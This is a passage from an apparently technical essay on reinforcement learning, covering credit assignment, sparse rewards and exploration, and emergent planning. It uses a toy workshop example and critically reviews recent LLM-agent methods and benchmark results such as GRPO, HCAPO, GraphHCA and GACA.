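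With large apple rewards, only the agent with value transport learned to look for the square. It learned faster with those rewards than the same agent without value transport did when apples were worth nothing. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key in the first phase to open a door in the third. A simpler agent with γ = 1 succeeded when the apple reward varied little but did worse as the variance rose. Value transport reduced the variance of the first phase's learning target nearly a hundredfold. It also worked across two long gaps, in a task where the key opened a room containing a square whose colour the agent needed in a still later phase.

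Hung and colleagues designed these tasks to have exactly this difficulty, and they call the algorithm heuristic. The agent's memory of a moment does not prove that the moment caused anything. On one task without long delays, misplaced credit seems to have made the agent slightly worse. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must find an elaborate sequence of moves before seeing any reward, the mechanism never triggered, because a learner that has received no reward has no value to transport.

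A third approach, *hindsight credit assignment*, comes from Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues. It compares how likely an action was when the agent took it with how likely the action looks once the outcome is known:

$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose an agent has completed four builds, has 16 steps left, and chooses to build again with probability 0.1. It can finish with 45 only if it builds now, so among episodes that end with 45, the probability of building at this point is 1. The ratio is therefore 10, and the build gets ten times the credit it otherwise would. If the workshop had a bell that did nothing, ringing it would be equally common in good and bad episodes, so its ratio would be 1. The numerator, $h$, is hard to obtain in practice, and the original method has to train another model to estimate it.

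None of these methods became a standard part of the largest training runs. OpenAI Five, from the same year, used PPO, a long discount horizon and a very large amount of play. In 2026, researchers returned to the idea of judging actions in hindsight when training language-model agents.

### Does more data solve it?

More experience averages out noise, so whole-return methods should improve with scale. It is less clear whether bootstrapping does too. Seohong Park and colleagues tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) using offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner works from a fixed store of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything itself. For several difficult simulated robot tasks, they enlarged the store to as many as a billion steps, up to 1,000 times the usual size. Several established algorithms stopped improving well short of solving the tasks, even with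 larger networks.

Park and colleagues attribute this to the length of the chain of estimates, which more data does not shorten. Each one-step update copies the next state's error and adds a little of its own. If every update overestimates by 0.01 and γ is 0.999, the errors can add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.999) = 10. If the learner instead sums 50 actual rewards before it relies on an estimate, the chain is one-fiftieth as long, and the same error per update adds up to only about 0.2.

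Their experiments support this explanation. Summing several rewards before bootstrapping helped, and so did splitting the policy into an upper level that sets intermediate goals and a lower level that pursues them. (The two-level agent of Li and colleagues had a similar advantage.) Both changes shorten the chain, though they change other things too. Long sums also have a drawback in the offline setting, because they reflect what the recorded agent did next rather than what the learner would do. A learner that can act for itself may discover and correct an overestimate by trying the action, but an offline learner cannot. The finding therefore suggests that scale alone does not remove accumulated bias, but it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

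### One score for a whole attempt

Many developers of language-model agents avoid the chain of estimates altogether. A value network for a large language model would be about as big as the model itself, and hard to train when reward is rare. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, does without one. Each attempt receives a reward $R_i$ at the end, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

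$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed attempt −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every step in it. If a shopping agent finds the right jacket after six good searches and then orders the wrong size, all six searches receive −0.58. If it opens three irrelevant pages on its way to a correct purchase in another attempt, each of those clicks receives +1.73.

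This is less foolish than it sounds, because the pushes in a group add up to zero. An irrelevant click that occurs in one of the two successes and three of the six failures receives 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is about zero. A useful search that occurs in both successes and only two of the failures receives 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3. Over many groups the useful steps gain. But with eight attempts and dozens of steps, many irrelevant steps will happen to occur more often in the successes, and training will strengthen them for the time being. GRPO is a whole-return method and has the noise of one. (If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.)

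Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point to a second weakness of GRPO, which is that it measures every step against the average result from the start of the task. Once the agent has found the right jacket, its chance of success may have risen from 25% to 90%, so comparing with 25% greatly understates the harm done by a mistake at this stage.

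An agent can still learn a lot from crude credit. Tan and colleagues quote results from ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, completes 14.8% of the tasks without extra training and 77.6% after GRPO.

### Credit for single steps

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to give different steps different credit without training a value network. GiGPO, by Lang Feng and colleagues, was an early one. It looks for states that several attempts at the same task reached, and compares the results that followed the different actions taken there.

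HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, reuses the hindsight ratio. After a successful attempt, the program inserts the outcome into the model's prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions that score above the attempt's average receive extra credit on top of GRPO's, and a low score in a successful attempt never leads to a penalty. This takes about 8% of training time because the model only has to score existing text. HCAPO compares an action with the other actions in the attempt, whereas the ratio in the original theory compares the action's probability with and without hindsight. An obvious step that the agent would have taken anyway can therefore score high, though its true ratio is close to 1.

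Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra scoring by means of Bayes' rule. If each action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the hindsight ratio is equal to

$$\rho = \frac{\text{chance of success after the action}}{\text{chance of success before it}}.$$

The program merges the eight attempts into one graph, in which identical states share a node, and estimates the chance of success at each node. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of that chance. An action that raises the chance from 25% to 50% receives a credit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that halves it receives −0.69. A good step in a failed attempt can receive credit if another attempt went through the same state and succeeded. Merging discards the number of steps left, which in the workshop can determine whether building is worthwhile. Zhu and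 colleagues partly make up for this with a discount of 0.95 per step, which favours shorter routes.

GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes GRPO-style credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO-style credit for each step. It gives more weight to a step's own credit the less probable the model's response was, relative to its other responses in the attempt. The rationale is that an improbable response often marks a point where the agent might well have acted differently. In a check on 32 tasks, the model did choose between different actions more often at such points.

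The success rates below, in percent, are for ALFWorld and for WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. All models are versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as quoted by Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
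| GRPO, as reported by Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

The apparently large gains are measured against unreliable baselines. Tan and colleagues copied GRPO's scores from the GiGPO paper instead of running GRPO themselves. Zhu and colleagues report that GRPO with the 7B model reaches 75.4% on WebShop, higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. On ALFWorld, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, report 83.6% for GRPO with the same 7B model, while the other two papers give 77.6% and 73.4%. That ten-point spread is as large as some of the improvements.

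The GACA experiments contain the most useful comparison, because they include a control that differs only in how it assigns credit. Using whole-attempt credit alone, the 1.5B model reached 85.9% on ALFWorld, 13 points above the usual published score for GRPO. Step credit alone gave 84.6%, the best fixed mixture 93.1% and the adaptive mixture 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled the adaptive weights among the steps of each attempt, the score fell to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weights. About 11 points of the adaptive mixture's 24-point lead over the published GRPO score therefore come from better credit assignment, and the rest from other differences in training and selection. The evidence for even those 11 points is thin, because the researchers trained one model per size and picked the checkpoint with the best validation score, and their error margins cover only repeated tests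 of that checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues changed the reward itself. Before each action, their agent writes a short judgment of how the attempt is going. The program converts each judgment to +0.1, 0 or −0.1 and adds the sum to the final reward. This bonus is zero at first, while the judgments are still poor, and fades out before training ends so that the agent does not end up optimising for favourable judgments. With the 7B model, success on ALFWorld rose from 83.6% to 95.3%. Most of that gain came from writing the judgments before acting, which raised success to 92.2% without any reward for them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better reasoning before each action rather than better credit assignment.

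### From short chores to long projects

ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and WebShop is usually limited to 15. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with GRPO took about 8 steps per WebShop purchase, and those trained with HCAPO took about 6. An agent that repairs a large program or carries out a research project may take hundreds or thousands of steps. The best ALFWorld scores are also now so close to 100% that the benchmark is hardly useful for comparing methods.

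The benchmarks also suit GiGPO and GraphHCA because both methods depend on different attempts reaching identical states. This happens constantly in a small text game, which has a limited number of rooms and cupboards. On the open web or in a long coding project, two attempts soon stop reaching identical states. GraphHCA gives no step credit in a state where only one action was ever taken, so without shared states it becomes plain GRPO.

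Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on longer tasks in *Self-Credit*. They trained agents to answer hard questions by searching through documents. When an agent's working memory gets too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. The citations serve as a first guess at credit, much as Temporal Value Transport rewards what the agent later retrieves from memory. Since a model could learn to cite everything, the program checks the citations against other attempts at the same question, matching similar turns, such as two searches that return mostly the same documents. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It gets no extra credit if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and a heavier penalty if only failed attempts cite it, at least twice.

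On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of such questions with a fixed collection of documents, Self-Credit scored 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Part of this difference comes from the summaries, which let the agent continue for about 38 turns on average, against 11 to 13 without them. A fairer comparison is a method that uses summaries but assigns credit uniformly, which scored 32.1% and 36.9%. The remaining gain of eight to ten points can be attributed to better credit, though the test had 83 questions.

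GiGPO did very well on ALFWorld but gave mixed results here. It beat GRPO with the larger model, scoring 38.2%, but not with the smaller one, where it scored 26.1%. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, a third model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and only 13.3% after GiGPO. Yin and colleagues ran GiGPO as a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully. Still, a method that beats GRPO by about 14 points in one setting and trails it by 21 in another has not solved credit assignment in general. The gains on ALFWorld and WebShop show that whole-attempt credit wastes information even in short tasks. They are weak evidence about which method would recover that information over a thousand steps, which is far more than 40 turns.

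### A good investment that training discourages

In the workshop, the effect of an early build on the expected total reward depends on how often the agent builds later. Suppose rewards are not discounted and the agent starts out building with probability 0.1 at every step. It completes five builds in only 4% of episodes, and often too late for them to be worthwhile. A build at the first step therefore lowers its expected total reward by 0.37, and even a learner with perfect advantage estimates would make that build less likely. The effect becomes positive only when the probability of building reaches about 0.12, and it is about +1 at a probability of 0.5.

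Those estimates are accurate, but only for the agent's current behavior. Noisy credit makes the problem worse. With groups of eight attempts, as in GRPO, about 70% of groups contain no attempt with five builds. In each of these groups, the attempts with the fewest builds have the highest total reward, so the algorithm makes every action in them more likely.

Credit for the late reward can reach the first build by working backwards through the later ones. With four builds done and 16 steps left, a fifth build raises the expected total by about 13, so a learner that assigns credit step by step tends to strengthen building there. Once the fifth build is likely, the fourth becomes worthwhile, then the third, and so on back to the first. But the agent has to reach four builds with enough time left, and at the start of training it does this by the halfway point in only about 1% of episodes. Every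 update that discourages the first build makes such episodes rarer still. An overseer who approved each build as it happened could solve this problem, though the agent would then be learning from the overseer's foresight. Without such help, an agent trained with γ = 1 can still learn to gather at every step, even when building yields more than twice as much reward.

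## Sparsity: how a learner finds a reward it has never received

An agent in the workshop always has some reward to learn from, because even careless gathering earns some. Suppose instead that the workshop gives no reward until the end of the episode, and then gives a reward of 1 only if the agent built at the first five steps and gathered at the other 15. An agent that tosses a coin at each step gets all 20 choices right about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or roughly once in a million. The other episodes end with zero reward, and better credit assignment doesn't help with them because there is no reward to trace back to earlier choices.

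Adding a reward at the halfway point, for getting the first ten choices right, shortens the search. Random play earns this reward about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes. Once the agent has learned the first half, it needs about another thousand episodes to find the second half. The episode counts for the two searches add instead of multiplying, so the agent needs about two thousand episodes instead of a million.

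The same arithmetic applies to language models trained with GRPO, since a group in which every attempt fails teaches nothing. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − $p$)⁸:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 4% | 28% |
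| 15% | 73% |

### When random play is good enough

In the worst case, a learner has to try nearly every sequence of actions. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any algorithm, some task with $T$ steps and $A$ possible actions at each step will require about $T \times A^T/2$ steps of experience. Yet programs that explore more or less at random have learned many video games, so most games must be easier than the worst case.

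They are easier because a good move usually helps a little even if everything after it is random. In the original workshop, a first build raises the average total of an agent that chooses its actions by coin toss by about 1. Each of the next four builds helps by a similar amount, and after five builds gathering is ahead by 3. An agent that always takes the action with the better average under random play will therefore build five times and then gather, which is the best plan.

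Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in about two-thirds of 155 benchmark tasks. In most of the others, a learner that looked a few actions ahead before assuming random play would also choose correctly. They built an algorithm on this idea called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which works through an episode one step at a time. For every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, GORP plays $m$ episodes that begin with the actions it has already fixed, continue with that sequence and finish at random. It averages the returns, fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. In total this takes

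$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

steps of experience. The *effective horizon* is the exponent at the cheapest choice of $k$:

$$H = \min_k \,(k + \log_A m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

In the original workshop, the learner only needs to look one action ahead, using roughly 100 episodes per action, so $H$ is about 1 + log₂ 100 ≈ 7.6. In the all-or-nothing workshop, $H$ is about 20, the full length of the episode. If the original workshop instead gives its total reward at closing time, $H$ stays at 7.6, because random play earns the same totals as before. By this measure, delaying rewards does not make a task harder to explore, but making them depend on one exact sequence does.

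The effective horizon also depends on how the learner behaves at the start. If an agent starts out building with probability 0.1, a single early build lowers its expected total, but two builds in a row give an average total of 18.6, slightly more than the 18.3 from two gathers. With this starting behavior, GORP would find the best plan using $k$ = 2 and several hundred episodes per pair of actions.

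The 155 tasks consist of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds, most of them cut to between 10 and 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues enumerated every state of every task, tens of millions in the largest, to calculate the effective horizon or a close bound on it. They then trained PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, for five million steps on each task. PPO found the best policy in 80 of the 104 tasks where one-step comparison under random play is optimal, but only 15 of the other 51.

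The predicted amount of experience had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. The amounts the two algorithms needed were about as closely correlated with each other, at 0.77. A cut-off on the prediction correctly sorted 86% of tasks into those PPO would solve and those it would not. That is well above the 61% from always guessing "solved", though the cut-off was chosen to work best on these same tasks. For DQN the gain was smaller, 86% against 75%.

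These tasks have no randomness and a fixed list of actions, and nobody can enumerate the states of a realistic problem to calculate its effective horizon in advance. The measure also ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones. A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, addresses some of these limits. It adds randomness by repeating the previous action 25% of the time, and replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that predicts returns under random play and can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. The new algorithm did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both could solve, and never solved one where both failed. The network still learns each task separately, so it doesn't capture transfer between tasks.

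### Bonuses for novelty

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play almost never scores, so its average rewards don't show which action is better. DQN scored zero there in 2015. For such games, researchers have long used a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple version adds β/√N to the reward on the Nth visit to a state. In the workshop, a bonus of 10/√N for reaching a given number of builds is, until the hundredth visit, larger than the reward of 1 the agent gives up by building. By then the agent has probably reached the fifth build.

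Video-game screens rarely repeat exactly, so counting visits to each screen does not work well. Many programs instead train a network to predict something about the screen and use its error as the bonus, since errors are larger for unfamiliar screens. If the network predicts the next image, the agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, because the noise stays unpredictable. If the bonus never fades, training keeps rewarding exploration, and the agent may keep exploring when it should be collecting points.

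Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses an archive instead of a bonus. It stores the situations it has reached, along with the saved state of the game. It repeatedly restores a saved state, plays at random from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. Like the halfway reward, this breaks a long search into a chain of short ones, but nobody has to choose the halfway point. Once the program has found a high-scoring run, it trains a policy to score reliably, starting near the end of the run and working backwards. Its average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was over 43,000, nearly four times the previous best. The final policy trains on the game's own score, so it has no built-in incentive to seek novelty. The search phase, though, relies on being able to reload saved games without limit.

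### Reward shaping

A designer who knows roughly what progress looks like can reward it directly. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change which behaviour earns the most reward. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its *potential*, with zero for the end of the episode, and adds to each reward the amount

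$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. Summed over an episode of $T$ steps, these additions cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Except for the first and last states, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The remainder depends only on where the episode started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. The same holds from any later state. The cyclist would lose as much reward by riding away from the goal as riding towards it had gained.

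In the workshop, suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 4 for each completed build. Every build then pays 4 at once, and at closing time the agent has to pay all of it back. A plain bonus of 4 per build has no repayment:

| Plan | Original total | With a plain bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gathers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 builds, then 15 gathers | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| 20 builds | 0 | 80 | 0 |

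With the plain bonus, the best policy is to build until closing time and never gather anything. The potential removes the incentive to do this, but only for a learner that connects the later deduction with the builds. The deduction comes up to 20 steps later, so a learner that is bad at assigning credit over long delays may treat the potential like a plain bonus for some time. The theorem guarantees that the potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that training will find that policy.

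The most helpful potential is the value of each state under the best policy. At the first step of the workshop, the reward would then be 1 + 42 − 45 = −2 for gathering and 0 for building, so even a learner that looked only at the next reward would build. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, and it is hard to predict how much rougher potentials will help. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 77 shaped versions of their grid worlds and used the effective horizon to predict how shaping would change learning time. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

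### Starting near the goal

A designer can also start the agent close to the reward instead of adding rewards. If the first 19 choices in the all-or-nothing workshop are already made correctly, an agent choosing at random gets the last one right half the time. Once the agent has learned that choice, the designer starts it one step earlier, so it again has only one new choice to learn. Each step takes about two tries, so the agent finds the whole plan in about 40 episodes.

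This *reverse curriculum* requires a successful run to start from and the ability to place the agent anywhere along it. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents in ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping tasks. Training starts near the end of a successful reference run and moves back a few steps whenever the agent becomes reliable from the current position. The program samples several short openings from each starting point, then several continuations of each opening. It credits an opening if its continuations often succeed. The reference runs cover only a small part of what can happen, so in a second stage the agent starts from the beginning and practises in situations it reached by itself.

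The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and the 7-billion-parameter model 96.1%. Both scores were higher than those of the other training methods that Du and colleagues compare. GiGPO came closest at the smaller size, with 86.7%. But ALFWorld is only a mild test of a remedy for sparse reward, because the smaller model already completes about 4% of the tasks before training. At that rate, more than a quarter of its groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

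Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, chose a task on which the untrained model never succeeds. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each leading out from the centre, and has to give the path to a particular tip. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO and with three methods meant to help when success is rare, by assigning credit to single steps, rewarding partial progress or encouraging varied answers. All four methods scored zero on this task, but all four worked on small graphs, where the model's success rate before training was about 20%.

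The step-by-step methods failed because they measure whether a step raises the chance of success, and that chance was zero both before and after each step. Prakash and Buvanesh then had a stronger model estimate the chances, which gave a signal on at least half the steps. The trained model still failed and often ended up repeating the same characters.

Adding easier graphs to the training set, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier graphs mattered. After practice on graphs with two branches, the model tended to explore two branches and then guess. After practice on branches of two nodes, it looked up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. Neither habit helps with ten long branches. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so the designer doesn't need to know the right difficulty in advance. A model trained only on the five-by-five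 graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, so much of the search for the hard reward had taken place on another task. The effective horizon of the ten-by-ten graph alone cannot account for that earlier search.

### Skills that last many steps

A learner can also shorten the search by making fewer, larger choices. Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh use the term *option* for a small policy with its own rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door". If the workshop agent has two options, one that builds five times and one that gathers five times, a 20-step episode contains four choices, and the perfect plan is one of 16. Credit then has to pass back through four decisions instead of 20.

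The options also limit what the agent can find. If each lasted four steps instead of five, the agent could build four times, which is useless, or eight times, which leaves 12 gathers and a total of 36. It would learn to invest but never reach 45. Designers have therefore wanted programs to discover suitable options themselves, but attempts to learn them by reinforcement have often produced useless ones.

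In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such skills inside sequence models, which, like language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence. They trained the models on recordings of agents visiting coloured places in a certain order, some in a grid world and some with a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings did not include rewards or the agents' destinations. Yet in the grid world, simple classifiers could identify an agent's current destination from the model's internal activity, so the model had learned to represent a destination that stays the same for many steps, even though it predicted only one action at a time.

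They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer that activity while keeping the first model fixed. It learned to apply one steering pattern until the agent reached a destination and then switch to another, although nobody had marked where one leg of the route ended and the next began. New tasks had longer routes in unfamiliar orders and gave a single reward for completing the whole route. The pretrained model succeeded at them about once in a million attempts. GRPO, applied to individual actions, failed to learn within a million episodes, but reinforcement learning over steering patterns reached a high success rate.

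In a control experiment, the metacontroller had to choose a new pattern at every step. It also succeeded fairly often at first, but did not improve. Good first attempts were not enough, because the agent needed longer-lasting choices to work out which of them had earned the reward. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the tasks are simple and built to have this kind of structure. The recordings also consisted of journeys to the same coloured places, so the model had already learned to reach them, and the new skill was combining them.

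### Pretraining as exploration

For language models, the main remedy is to pretrain on human text before reinforcement learning starts. A program that chose tokens at random would almost never write a working proof. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate the people who wrote the text, which makes a correct answer likely enough to appear within a few attempts. Reward can then make correct answers more common.

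Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, put this in mathematical form. Their *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the pretrained model. It is roughly the number of responses the pretrained model must generate before a good one appears. They prove, for a simplified class of language models, that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about this many samples, unless it has to stay so close to the pretrained model that the task becomes easier. Clever exploration can greatly reduce how many of the sampled responses need grading, but the algorithm still has to generate them.

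If reward can act only on what the model already produces occasionally, training should mostly make those occasional successes more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests this on 29 grade-school maths problems that a small Qwen model solved only after training. Before training, its single most likely answer to each problem was wrong, but when it made 64 random attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once. In a separate run, however, much longer training did improve reasoning modestly.

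In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in an answer reinforcement learning makes a difference. Training had raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid reached 18.4%. A few changed tokens can redirect a whole answer, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Training had made the model better on a single attempt but its answers less varied, which could make it harder for the model to find rewards it has not yet received.

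Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this limit. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved only rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models learned to solve problems they could not solve before, but the first solutions came from the teacher.

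These results fit the consensus described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its competence. The graph experiment is an example of new behaviour, since the model learned from easier graphs to solve a task it had never solved.

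### How much of the solution comes from outside?

Some people conclude that reinforcement learning from a distant reward never works by itself, and that every success depends on structure somebody supplied in advance. OpenAI Five had hand-made rewards for smaller achievements, Go-Explore could reload saved games, and language models start from an enormous record of human problem-solving. A program that tried every possible policy and kept the best could find any strategy without such help, but it would need an impossible amount of computation. Training that works in practice tries far fewer policies, and someone who knows what guided it can make a fair guess at where it will end up. If this view is right, "reinforcement learning on a sparse reward" is a poor basis for predicting an agent's behaviour, because the phrase leaves out most of what shaped it.

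The usual reply is that a learned model is part of the learner. DeepMind's program MuZero learns from its own play to predict the consequences of its moves. Nobody gives it chess strategies, and someone reading its source code could say only that it will probably use strategies that win. So training can be structured enough to succeed and still allow solutions that its designers did not foresee. A more capable learner might also set its own intermediate goals and practice tasks, as people do.

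Both sides agree that unguided search fails, but they disagree about how much freedom the guidance leaves the learner. The experiments partly support each side. The graph-searching model learned from outcome-only reward to explore a branch and back out of it, without being shown how. But the model that practised on two branches learned to search two branches, so the training tasks largely determined the strategy.

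If learners find rewards mainly through the structure they are given, their long plans should mostly recombine steps that were common in the pretraining data or the practice tasks, and progress should be slow where practice is hard to arrange. An essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives a reason to expect such slow progress. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the software, but they cannot run the same business or election campaign a thousand times, and the result may take years. If the learner's own model matters more, skills from repeatable tasks should carry over to such projects and sometimes lead to strategies absent from the data. The essay treats this as an open question.

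An experimenter could test the two views in the workshop by pretraining an agent on recordings in which nobody builds more than four times. Imitation would make a fifth build very unlikely, and the recordings would show only that building reduces reward. If supplied structure is decisive, further training on reward should make the agent gather at every step. But an agent that had learned from other tasks that projects often bring reward once they are complete might try the fifth build anyway.

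## Planning: whether the agent computes ahead or has learned habits that pay

If training succeeds, the workshop agent builds five times and then gathers. It may be acting on a stored value for building, or it may calculate at the first step what building will lead to. Either way it earns 45, and an observer who watches it only in the usual workshop cannot tell which it is doing.

Changing the workshop's rules can show whether an agent calculates ahead or repeats a habit. Suppose a sign at the entrance gives the number of builds needed and the reward for each gather afterwards. One day it reads "eight builds, reward 4", with 12 steps until closing time. Eight builds and four gathers earn 16, while gathering at every step earns 12. An agent that makes its usual five builds and then gathers earns only 7. An agent that reads the sign and calculates ahead can earn 16 on its first visit after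 the change.

### What counts as planning

Calculating ahead like this is called *decision-time planning*. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for it. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

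DeepMind's MuZero meets these conditions by design. Before each move, it uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to try out possible continuations in its learned model of the game, explores the promising ones further, and chooses the action with the best predicted long-term result. MuZero learns to make these predictions in training, but programmers wrote the search. The harder question is whether a model-free agent, without a programmed search, can develop one inside its network.

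A learned habit can look as far-sighted as planning, because credit assignment has already connected the early action with the late reward during training. The trained agent can then act without predicting anything.

An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 18 degrees. It can keep a house warm all winter without representing any future actions, so it does not plan under this definition. A more elaborate thermostat might simulate the next few hours under several heating schedules and choose the cheapest one that keeps the room warm. That thermostat does plan, but only because its designer gave it a planning procedure.

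A chess player who follows ten memorised opening moves has a sequence of future actions in mind, but she isn't planning in this sense, because she isn't predicting where the moves lead. Other players worked that out long ago. She starts planning when her opponent plays something unexpected and she compares possible replies.

An agent that escapes from a maze it has never seen could be planning or following a learned habit. If it sees the maze from above, traces a route, notices a dead end and switches to another route before moving, it meets all three conditions. But it could also get out of many mazes without planning, by following the wall on its right. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to choose the mazes carefully or look inside the agent.

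### Why late reward might favour planning

*Sokoban* is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can push but not pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used it because simple memorisation should fail there. The argument that reward for solving such puzzles will produce a planner has five premises:

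1. Training strengthens whatever computation leads to a higher return, and credit for a late success reaches the early moves.
2. The situations are new. Each episode has a different layout, so a list of moves that solved one level will not solve the next.
3. Some mistakes are irreversible. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so the agent cannot safely find the right push by trying several.
4. There are too many cases to memorise. An 8 × 8 area allows about 24 trillion arrangements of four boxes, four targets and a player, even before counting walls. The network in the main experiments has about 1.3 million parameters.
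5. The network is able to work out consequences, and training can get it there through small changes that each raise the return a little.

The last premise is the least certain. A partly learned ability to plan could be useless, just as four builds in the workshop are worse than none. Partial planning does help in Sokoban, where an agent that predicts the result of only two pushes already avoids some dead ends.

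Planning is useful when an agent faces new situations in which the best action depends on distant consequences. Rewards are often delayed in such situations, but the delay is not what makes planning useful. The fixed workshop has delayed rewards but only about a hundred states, so a table of habits is enough. In Sokoban, even if a teacher graded every move immediately, the agent would still have to find a good move on an unfamiliar board.

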